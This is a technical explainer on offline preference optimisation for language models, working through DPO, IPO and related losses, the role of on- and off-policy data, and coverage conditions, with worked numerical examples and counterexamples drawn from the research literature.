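# What offline preference optimisation can and cannot learn from a narrow, off-policy dataset

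## Preference pairs, offline training and who wrote the responses

Offline preference optimisation adjusts a language model using comparisons between responses. Developers collect prompts, obtain two responses to each, and have a person or another model mark the better one. They then train the model on this stored data without adding to it. The method is part of post-training, which comes after a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), dates from 2023 and is still widely used.

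Researchers call the model being trained the policy. For a prompt $x$, it assigns each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words). Training usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce good example responses. A frozen copy of this starting model, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is kept for comparison with the policy. The two are identical until the first update changes the policy.

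### From labels to a loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to make a preference pair. The SFT model produces two responses to one prompt, and a human labeller picks the one they prefer. That response is called the chosen response, $y_w$, and the other is the rejected response, $y_l$. The label records which response the labeller preferred, but not how strongly.

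To turn such labels into something a developer can maximise, most methods assume that every response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that labels are noisy readings of the difference between two rewards. The Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, gives the noise a definite shape:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

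Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model also rules out circular preferences, where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A.

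The goal of training is then high reward at a limited distance from the reference model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses, and beta sets the weight of this penalty. Developers use the penalty because they have only an estimate of the reward, which is most reliable near the responses it came from. Without the penalty, the policy could move far from those responses and produce text whose reward is overestimated. The penalty also preserves some variety in what the model writes.

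This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. For each prompt the objective then equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy. The KL term is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself.

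The best policy can depend heavily on beta. Suppose the reference model gives a certain response one time in a thousand, and this response has a reward 1 higher than every alternative. The best policy gives it about 0.27% of the time when beta is 1, and about 96% of the time when beta is 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues used both values in their experiments, and tried settings from 0.05 to 5 on one task.

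Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. DPO gets around this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between two responses to the same prompt. Substituting one into the other makes $Z(x)$ cancel. What remains is the probability of a label written in terms of two policies, and the last step is to put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and choose it so as to make the observed labels as likely as possible:

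$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big], \qquad \hat r_i = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)} \quad \text{for } i = w, l$$

Here $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, which DPO computes from the policy. Minimising the loss raises $\hat r_w$ relative to $\hat r_l$, with most of the weight on pairs where $\hat r_l$ is currently higher.

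Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, noticed a weakness in this loss. If one response always beats another in the data, Bradley-Terry can fit the labels perfectly only with an infinite gap in reward, and the DPO optimum drives the loser's probability to zero whatever the value of beta. This need not reflect a unanimous preference, because a response that 80% of people prefer will often win every time in a handful of labels. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the gap a finite target:

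$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right]$$

### Why fixed datasets became common

Computing either loss requires the probabilities of two stored responses under two models but no newly generated text, which is largely why DPO is popular. The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate reward model to the pairs. It then runs a loop in which the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), updates the policy. Song and colleagues note that the reward model is often a large language model itself, and that PPO may need another network, called a critic. A developer who switches to DPO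 can drop this loop and download someone else's pairs.

Early results also suggested that the saving came with almost no loss of quality. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO, with almost no tuning, beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Those 2023 experiments used models of at most 6 billion parameters, and later comparisons have often favoured online training. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found an advantage for training with fresh samples but described offline algorithms as "much simpler and cheaper to implement". *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) acknowledges similar evidence but still defends further work on offline methods. Labelling costs matter too, because a method that refreshes its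 pairs needs a human or a model to judge them throughout training.

### When the data arise, and who wrote them

Discussions of preference data often conflate two distinctions. The first is when the data are created. An offline method trains on pairs that existed before training began, while an online method samples and labels new pairs during training. The second is who wrote the responses. Responses are on-policy if the current policy wrote them and off-policy if they came from any other source, including an earlier version of the same model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two distinctions in the same way, and counts responses replayed from earlier policies as off-policy, along with human demonstrations and the outputs of teacher models.

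Some papers use "on-policy" more loosely. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts pairs from "a recent checkpoint" of the model as on-policy. *Post-Training, Finetuning, and Steering* (2026), which concerns robots, applies the term to anything the starting policy collected, so a dataset stays on-policy throughout training, however much the model changes. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) is stricter and treats a response as on-policy only in the training round in which it was sampled. The strict definition is more useful here because it ties the term to a moment in training, which makes the drift visible.

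The original DPO experiments include a clear case of offline, off-policy training. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset holds 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses from a large model that Rafailov and colleagues could not identify. They used these pairs to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open model that had written none of the responses. No SFT model was available for these data, so they first fine-tuned Pythia on the chosen responses and used the result as the reference model. This brings the policy closer to the model that wrote the responses, but it uses only the chosen response from each pair. Their summarisation data were less off-policy, because the responses came from a different SFT model with similar training.

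The responses in an offline dataset can also be sampled from the model being trained, before DPO begins, as the DPO recipe prescribes when no public dataset is being reused. In *OffSeeker* (2026), for example, which trains agents to carry out long research tasks, the SFT model made several attempts at each task. *OffSeeker* paired each of the two best-scoring attempts with each of the two worst and discarded pairs with tied scores, which left about 21,000. It then ran DPO on these pairs to avoid the expense of online reinforcement learning.

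Pairs sampled from the reference model are on-policy only at the first training step. Each update changes the policy slightly while the dataset stays the same, so the mismatch tends to grow as training proceeds. In the invented example above, with beta at 0.1, a policy that fully optimised the training objective would give one particular response 96% of the time, but only about one in 500 pairs sampled from the reference model would include that response. So a dataset can be fully on-policy when training starts and still contain very little information about the text the finished model should produce.

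*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) took 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and compared the stored responses with new ones from the model about to be trained. As expected, each starting model tested gave higher probability to its own responses. This confirms that popular public preference pairs are off-policy for the models people train on them, even before training shifts those models.

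*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo et al., 2024) makes IPO online and on-policy by keeping its loss and changing only the source of the responses. The current policy writes both responses in each pair, and a trained preference model labels them. This changes the solution from a policy whose responses people prefer to those of whoever wrote the dataset, subject to a KL penalty, to a Nash equilibrium, where the policy is the best reply to itself. For DPO, by contrast, if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the ideal policy $\pi^*$ is a stationary point whether the pairs are stored or fresh. This suggests that who wrote the responses matters for DPO mainly when conditions are not ideal, such as when there are too few pairs or the pairs leave out whole kinds of response.

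Training can be online without being on-policy. For example, a replay buffer stores responses from earlier rounds and mixes them with the latest ones. PPO can also be off-policy, to a lesser degree. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) explains that PPO can use one sampled response for several updates, and that it filters out responses whose probability has changed too much since the policy wrote them. Calandriello and colleagues' IPO-MD variant is deliberately off-policy, because it samples from a blend of the current policy and the reference model. Developers also mix sources within a single dataset. The experiments in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* follow a recipe in which the model writes a batch of responses before DPO starts and developers add these to existing off-policy pairs.

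### Coverage and narrowness

What a model can learn from a fixed dataset depends on the data's coverage, which is how well the distribution that produced the data includes the responses a given policy would produce. Coverage is measured by dividing the policy's probability of giving a response by the data source's probability of giving it. If the policy gives a response one time in ten and the source gives it one time in ten thousand, the ratio is 1,000 and the data cover that response badly. Because coverage is relative to a policy, the same dataset may cover the reference model well and the trained model poorly. Formal conditions, given later, specify how small the ratio has to be and for which policies.

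Narrowness is a looser idea, because a dataset can be narrow in its prompts, its responses, the generators that wrote the responses, or the judges who compared them. In the DPO experiments, for example, every prompt in the summarisation data is a Reddit post. Responses can be narrow even when the prompts are varied. The two responses in a pair may be close paraphrases, or a selection rule may drop part of the range, as *OffSeeker* does by keeping only the best and worst attempts. If a single generator wrote all the responses, its typical length, tone and errors will run through every pair. Adding more generators helps only to the extent that they write differently.

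A preference label depends on the judge as well as the responses, though this is easy to overlook. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the probability that one response beats another as an average over the humans one might ask, but data from three annotators estimate the average of those three. In one of the DPO experiments, the only judge was a classifier that rated how positive a film review sounded. That was fine for a test with a known right answer, but it would be a very odd standard for an assistant. Covering more responses doesn't solve this problem, because a dataset could include every response the policy will ever give and still record only one judge's preferences. Good coverage of responses to one kind of prompt, such as Reddit posts, is also no evidence about a different kind, such as a question on tenancy law.

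## What a fixed set of comparisons leaves undetermined

For each pair, the DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's, relative to the same ratio under the reference model. Policies that give the same ratio for every pair have the same loss, even if they differ in almost every other way.

### Four responses and one comparison

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. The dataset compares A with B many times, and A wins 75% of the comparisons. No pair contains C or D. Beta is 0.5.

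A and B are equally likely under the reference model, so the average loss is

$$-0.75\log\sigma(h) - 0.25\log\sigma(-h), \qquad h = 0.5\,\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}$$

The loss reaches its minimum where $\sigma(h)=0.75$, so $h=\ln 3$ and A is nine times as likely as B. The probabilities of C and D do not appear in the formula. Any policy that keeps A and B at 9:1 therefore has the same minimal loss, whatever probabilities it gives C and D.

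To compare such policies, we can assign the four responses true rewards of $\ln 3$, $0$, $2\ln 3$ and $-\ln 3$, or about 1.1, 0, 2.2 and −1.1. These rewards fit the labels because a gap of $\ln 3$ makes A beat B 75% of the time. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, which is 9 for A, 1 for B, 81 for C and 1/9 for D, then rescales. The last column below gives the training objective's value.

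| Policy | A | B | C | D | DPO loss | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% | 0.693 | 0.55 |
| Gradient descent on separate logits | 84.4% | 9.4% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0.562 | 0.78 |
| Best policy for these rewards | 47.3% | 5.3% | 47.3% | 0.06% | 0.562 | 1.07 |
| Policy that nearly always gives D | 0.81% | 0.09% | 0.10% | 99% | 0.562 | −2.53 |

The policy that nearly always gives the worst response has the same loss as the best policy, and a lower loss than the untrained model. More comparisons of A with B would not distinguish these two policies. If C and D swapped rewards, the best policy would give D about 47% of the time, but the dataset would be the same.

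The gradient descent row comes from a simple policy in which each response has its own adjustable score, called a logit. The policy turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Training raises A's logit by $\ln 3$, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's and D's unchanged. The exponentiated scores become 1.35, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05, and dividing by their sum, 1.6, gives the probabilities in the table. C and D each lose more than a third of their probability, although nobody has judged them. If the reference model had instead given A 10% and B 80%, the same labels would have raised C and D from 5% to 7.5% each.

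Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a general result about policies that minimise the loss. For each prompt, we can multiply such a policy's probabilities for the responses in the data by a common factor and spread the remaining probability over the other responses in any way, and the new policy will also minimise the loss. They also prove that repeated rounds of DPO converge to the right answer in a simplified linear model, but this proof avoids the problem by assuming that every response has some chance of entering the data.

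Another of their theorems is that a gradient step does not change the probability of an unseen response. In the four-response example, this is nearly true of the first step, when A and B are still equally likely. Over the whole run, C's logit does not change, but its probability falls from 0.05 to 0.031 because the four probabilities must sum to one.

The loss does not determine the probabilities of even the responses in the data. *C2-DPO* (2025) calls the problem underspecified, because the loss places only one condition on two probabilities, those of the preferred and rejected responses. Both can rise in proportion until they add up to one, or shrink in proportion towards zero, without changing the loss. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this "likelihood underdetermination".

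Real datasets usually leave more undetermined than the example does, since many pairs have only one label. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair, again with a separate parameter for each response. The loss then approaches its minimum whenever the probabilities of the rejected responses fall to zero and every chosen response keeps some probability, however small. A policy can meet this condition while putting nearly all its probability on text that is not in the data. Beta affects how fast training approaches such policies but does not exclude any of them.

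*Explicit Preference Optimization* similarly concludes that, for datasets with one labelled pair per prompt, the policies that minimise the loss do not depend on the reference model. Trained models often still resemble their reference model, but much of this resemblance comes from where training starts and from limits such as early stopping.

One remedy is to add a rule for the unseen responses. Guo and colleagues rewrite the DPO loss as two terms. The first raises or lowers each response's probability according to how often it wins, and the second pulls the policy towards the reference model and needs no labels. Standard DPO computes both terms on the labelled responses only. If the second were computed over every possible response, the policy that minimises the loss, where one exists, would multiply the reference probabilities of all unseen responses by the same constant. In the example,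 C and D would stay equally likely. This excludes the policy that gives D 99% of the time, but it also excludes the best policy, in which C is far more likely than D.

Nobody can list every possible response, so the practical method, PRO, treats all the unseen ones as a single response. Its probability is one minus the total for the labelled responses, which requires no extra computation. PRO controls the total probability of unseen responses, but its loss does not determine how that probability is divided among them.

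### What shared parameters do with unseen responses

A real language model computes every probability from the same parameters instead of giving each response its own logit, so an update that favours A over B usually changes the probabilities of C and D too. For example, making the opening words of A more likely also makes other responses that begin with those words more likely, unless their later tokens become less likely.

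Training on one response can also change the likelihood of others with a similar meaning. Kim and colleagues trained a model on a single pair for one gradient step. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, while the likelihood of unrelated responses barely changed. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely, although it was not in the data.

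Song and colleagues give a small example in which this kind of sharing leads to the right answer. There are three responses, each with two numerical features:

$$\phi(y_1) = (1,0), \qquad \phi(y_2) = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12), \qquad \phi(y_3) = (0,1)$$

The policy's logit for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, and the reference model gives each response a probability of one third. The true reward is also a weighted sum of the features, with weights of 1 and 10, so the three responses are worth 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints these weights in the opposite order, which would make $y_1$ the best response and contradict the result it then describes.) The dataset compares only $y_1$ and $y_2$, so the best response, $y_3$, is missing.

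DPO can change this policy only through its two weights. Write $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the changes in the weights, multiplied by beta. The differences in implicit reward are then

$$\hat r(y_2)-\hat r(y_1) = \tfrac12(v_2-v_1), \qquad \hat r(y_3)-\hat r(y_1) = v_2-v_1$$

With enough labels, the data fix the first difference at 4.5, its true value. The second must then be 9, which is also correct, although no comparison includes $y_3$. If beta is 1, the trained policy gives $y_3$ 98.9% of the time, $y_2$ 1.1% and $y_1$ about 0.01%. The probability of $y_2$, the usual winner in the data, has correctly dropped from 33% to 1%. The probability of chosen responses often falls in real training too, but there the drop is harder to interpret.

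The method gets $y_3$ right because the true reward is a weighted sum of these features. Suppose instead that the features track length, with $y_1$ a short answer, $y_2$ a medium one and $y_3$ a very long one, and that people like medium answers best. The labels comparing $y_1$ and $y_2$ could be the same as before, and DPO would move just as strongly towards the very long answer.

Song and colleagues also tested the idea in simulation. They gave 100 responses 16 features each and drew 10,000 pairs from the first 50, leaving the best response out of the data. DPO and an online reinforcement-learning method both raised the probability of the best response, while the probability of the preferred responses in the data fell. The researchers then removed the shared features, so that a comparison carried no information about responses outside the pair, and drew pairs from half of a set of 500 responses.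 DPO now raised the average probability of the unseen half, and could favour poor unseen responses over the best one.

The second result is puzzling because, under plain gradient descent on separate logits, each comparison adds to one logit exactly what it subtracts from another. From a uniform start, these changes can only increase the total exponentiated score of the responses in the data, so unseen responses should lose probability, as C and D did above. Perhaps the optimiser or the starting policy explains the difference. Both outcomes are compatible with the loss, so the outcome depends on the details of training. The same pairs may affect two models differently if the models represent the responses differently, and we cannot tell which effect to expect by inspecting the pairs.

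### Responses the policy has never produced

As training changes the policy, it may develop new behaviours, such as reaching answers by a new line of reasoning or making a new kind of mistake. The stored pairs contain no label for a new behaviour unless the dataset happens to include something similar. The policy may still handle the behaviour well by generalising from other pairs, but if it generalises badly, nothing in the dataset will correct it. In online training, a judge can assess the new behaviour once the policy samples it.

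A fixed set of pairs provides evidence only about responses that its contributors wrote, but these can include responses the policy could not already produce. Suppose a mathematician writes a proof that the policy would not find in a million attempts. A pair with this proof as the chosen response gives the policy direct evidence about the proof, which sampling from the policy would almost certainly miss. Training for longer on the same pairs does not provide evidence about responses that no contributor wrote.

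A developer may have only the responses that contributors wrote, without knowing the distribution they came from. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) starts from this assumption.

Including a good response in the data also does not guarantee that the policy will learn to produce it. In the formula for the best policy, the reward scales the response's reference probability. With beta at 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 over every alternative multiplies a small probability by about $e^{10}$, or 22,000. In the earlier example, these settings raised a response from one in a thousand to 96%, but a response that starts at $10^{-12}$ reaches only about $2\times10^{-8}$, or once in 45 million attempts. For the best policy to produce it half the time, the reward advantage would have to rise to about 2.8 or beta fall to about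 0.036.

Almost any long response is very unlikely as an exact string. A particular 40-token text has a probability of roughly $10^{-12}$ if the model gives each token a 50% chance. In practice, what matters is the total probability of all the responses that show a certain behaviour, such as every correct proof that uses a certain method. If these responses all have the same reward advantage, the objective multiplies the probability of each one, and so their total, by the same factor. An uncommon behaviour can therefore become dominant, while an extremely rare one stays rare.

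These figures describe the best policy for a known reward, and DPO on a finite dataset can exceed them. If the mathematician's proof wins every comparison in the dataset, the loss keeps falling as the proof's probability rises relative to its alternatives, however unlikely the proof was at first. How far it rises depends on how long training continues and how much each step raises it.

### Whether the gradient vanishes for unlikely responses

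Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, argue that DPO can hardly learn from such a response at all. Their method trains models that answer questions about images, using pairs the model generates itself, and the argument is part of their case against pairs from other sources. It concerns the gradient of the loss, which for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

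The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$ weights each pair's update. Zhang and colleagues consider what happens as the reference model's probability for the chosen response goes to zero. This probability is in the denominator of the implicit reward $\hat r_w$, so the reward goes to infinity and the weight goes to zero. They argue that the update therefore vanishes for the pairs from which the model could learn the most.

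The argument holds only if the reference model's probability falls while the policy's does not. That is impossible at the start of training, because the policy is a copy of the reference model. A chosen response with probability $10^{-12}$ under one has the same probability under the other, so the ratio is 1, the implicit reward is zero and the weight is one half, as it is for every other pair. *Explicit Preference Optimization* notes that, for DPO and IPO in general, the log ratio is zero whenever the policy equals the reference model, regardless of the preference data. The rest of the gradient does not vanish either. With a separate logit for each response, the slope of $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ in the chosen response's own logit is one minus its probability, which is close to 1 when the response is rare.

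Zhang and colleagues also argue that the KL penalty limits the policy to responses the reference model could give, because the penalty becomes infinite if the policy produces anything else. This is true of the ideal objective when the reference probability is exactly zero. But language models compute probabilities by exponentiating scores, which always gives a positive number, so in practice the obstacle is that some responses are very unlikely under the reference model, not that they are impossible.

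Their concern is better founded later in training. Suppose a chosen response starts with a probability of $10^{-12}$ and a rejected one with 0.5, beta is 0.1, and, for simplicity, the rejected response keeps its probability. Once training has multiplied the chosen response's probability by 22,000, the implicit rewards differ by 1 and the weight has dropped from 50% to 27%, but the chosen response's probability is still only $2\times10^{-8}$. If it ever caught up with the rejected one, the weight would be about 6%. As Guo and colleagues point out, the weight depends on the relative difference between the two responses, regardless of their absolute probabilities.

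A larger beta makes the weight fall much sooner. With beta at 1, the same 22,000-fold increase produces a reward difference of 10, and the weight drops to about 0.005%. Updates from this pair almost stop while the policy is still very unlikely to produce the response.

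## How much of the response space the data must cover

A dataset can't compare every possible response, so theorists ask how much it can leave out before training may produce a bad policy. They usually answer with a limit on the coverage ratio, which is the probability of a response under the policy divided by its probability under the data source. Song and colleagues use such limits to argue that DPO needs broader data than reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

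### Three coverage conditions

Their analysis assumes that the reference model wrote the responses, so $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the denominator. Global coverage requires one number, $C_{\text{glo}}$, to limit the ratio for every policy:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

If we don't restrict the policies, then for each response some policy always produces it, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$.

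Coverage within a KL ball asks for less. It limits the ratio only for policies that stay within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the reference model:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\varepsilon} \quad \text{for every } \pi \text{ with } \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\varepsilon$$

The data may cover more distant policies badly, which does no harm if training never produces one.

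The weakest condition concerns the best policy alone. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) states it for preference pairs as

$$C^{*} = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A small $C^*$ means that the data include plenty of the responses the best policy would write, even if they include almost none of those that bad policies would write. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) notes that this kind of coefficient depends on the strength of the penalty, because the best policy depends on it too. In the earlier example of a response that the reference model gives one time in a thousand, $C^*$ is about 2.7 when beta is 1 and about 960 when beta is 0.1, with the same data and rewards.

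### Policies that fit the data and still fail

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an early counterexample. The reference model gives each of two responses half the time and never gives a third. The dataset holds one pair, in which the first response is preferred to the second. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities and reaches its minimum when the second response's probability is zero. A policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss. PPO with an exact KL penalty could not produce this policy, since the penalty for giving the third response is infinite.

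Xu and colleagues prove that any policy PPO could reach with a reward model that fits the labels also minimises the DPO loss. They use the counterexample to show that the reverse is false, but it fails only because the third response has a reference probability of exactly zero. If every response has some reference probability, a policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the best policy for its own implicit reward. That implicit reward fits the labels as well as any other, so PPO could reach the same policy with a sufficiently flexible reward model.

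Song and colleagues object to the example for a different reason: it needs a deterministic preference, and hence an unbounded reward, and it lets the learned reward be wrong by any amount. Their own construction keeps the true rewards bounded and assumes that DPO has learned them accurately on the reference model's responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,Z(x)} - r(x,y)\right)^2\right]\le\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}$$

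This is more than preference labels can deliver, because they reveal only differences between rewards.

Suppose the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each and never gives $y_3$. Both covered responses have a true reward of 0, beta is 0.1 and $Z$ is 1. A policy whose implicit reward is 0.01 too low for both has a mean squared error of only 0.0001, and the difference between its two rewards is exactly right. But an implicit reward of −0.01 multiplies each probability by $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.905. The policy therefore gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ about 45% of the time each, and the remaining 9.5% has to go to $y_3$, which makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite and the training objective minus infinity. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO.

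With global coverage, by contrast, the same accuracy does guarantee a good policy. If $J$ is the training objective (expected reward minus the KL penalty), their bound is

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{dpo}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}}\big)$$

The proof starts from the fact that DPO's policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. The policy can therefore fall short of $\pi^*$ only through errors in that reward, measured on one response drawn from $\pi^*$ and another from $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$. The data control the error only when both responses come from the reference model. Drawing a response from a different policy can multiply the mean squared error by up to $C_{\text{glo}}$, so the factor for both responses is at most $C_{\text{glo}}^2$. Taking the square root gives the bound.

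### What the bound means for a language model

A language model gives every response a positive probability, so global coverage always holds and the infinite penalty never arises, but $C_{\text{glo}}$ can be very large. In Song and colleagues' summarisation experiments, responses can be up to 53 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{249}$ strings of that length, so at least one has a probability of $10^{-249}$ or less, and $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $10^{249}$. Ignoring constants, the theorem would guarantee a shortfall below 0.1 only if $\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}$ were below $10^{-500}$.

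A much cruder argument gives a tighter bound. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, beta is 0.1 and $C_{\text{glo}}$ is $10^{249}$, no policy can fall short of the best one by more than about 59, because the KL divergence cannot exceed $\log C_{\text{glo}}$. The theorem's bound is far above 59 for any achievable reward error, so it rules nothing out.

The failure also looks different when the reference probability of $y_3$ is tiny but not exactly zero. If $y_3$ in the three-response example has a reference probability of $10^{-12}$ and the worst possible reward, −1, the same policy still fits the data almost perfectly, because $y_3$ hardly ever appears in them. The KL divergence is now about 2.3. The policy falls short of the best one by about 0.33, while the bound, again ignoring constants, is $10^{10}$. Giving an unjudged and terrible response one time in ten is a real fault, but $C_{\text{glo}}$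 does not indicate how severe it is.

Treating each response separately also ignores generalisation. Song and colleagues have a second measure of coverage for models that describe each response by features $\phi(y)$. With $\mu$ for the data source, the coverage number of a response is

$$\phi(y)^\top\,\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\,\phi(y), \qquad \Sigma_\mu = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\phi(y)\phi(y)^\top\big]$$

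which is small when the data vary in the directions that describe the response. In their example with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), where the dataset omits the third response, the ratio for that response is infinite. If the other two appear equally often, its feature-based number is only 10, against 2 for each of them. This fits the result described earlier, in which DPO ranked the missing response correctly. The smaller number is a valid guide only if the true reward really is a weighted sum of the features, which nobody can check for a large language model.

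### How much depends on a bounded reward model

Song and colleagues' positive result for reinforcement learning replaces $C_{\text{glo}}$ with $C_\varepsilon$. It assumes that the learned reward always lies between $-R'$ and $R'$. The trained policy must score at least as well as the reference model on the learned objective. Its expected reward can be at most $2R'$ higher, so the penalty can be at most $2R'$ too, and

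$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{rlhf}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

The policy is therefore inside a KL ball of known size. By the earlier argument, its shortfall is of order $C_\varepsilon\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's responses.

For a real language model, $C_\varepsilon$ may be almost as large as $C_{\text{glo}}$. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL limit is 20. If a response has a reference probability of $10^{-249}$, a policy that gives it 3.5% of the time has a probability ratio above $10^{247}$ for that response. The policy can still stay within the limit, because the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 570, and 3.5% of 570 is about 20. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence can still allow an exponentially large ratio, and they assume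 that $C_\varepsilon$ is reasonably small.

The bounded reward helps more directly through the formula for the best policy. If learned rewards differ by at most $2R'$, exact optimisation can multiply any response's probability by at most $e^{2R'/\beta}$. With the same settings, this factor is about 490 million, whatever the length of the response. That is still too large for a useful guarantee, because keeping the shortfall below 0.1 would require a squared error of about $4\times10^{-20}$. With beta at 1, the factor drops to 7.4, and a squared error of about 0.0002 would be enough.

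The theoretical advantage of reinforcement learning comes largely from the limit on the reward. Song and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning would also fail on their counterexample if the reward model could give $y_3$ an unlimited score. They defend assuming a limit on the grounds that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas nothing comparable limits DPO's implicit reward on responses outside the data. This defence is reasonable, but a bounded reward model can still be wrong about unfamiliar responses, and clipping limits only how strongly the error can influence the policy.

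These results also assume that the reference model wrote the data. If another source did, coverage depends on how probable each response is under the policy relative to that source, and a KL penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model may not keep it near the source. Fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses first, as Rafailov and colleagues did with Pythia, reduces this mismatch.

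### Evidence from trained models

Xu and colleagues tested whether DPO favours responses outside the data. They first used a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, with small neural networks as the policy and the reward model. The dataset covered only some pairs for each prompt. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO's explicit KL penalty stopped the policy from exploiting these errors.

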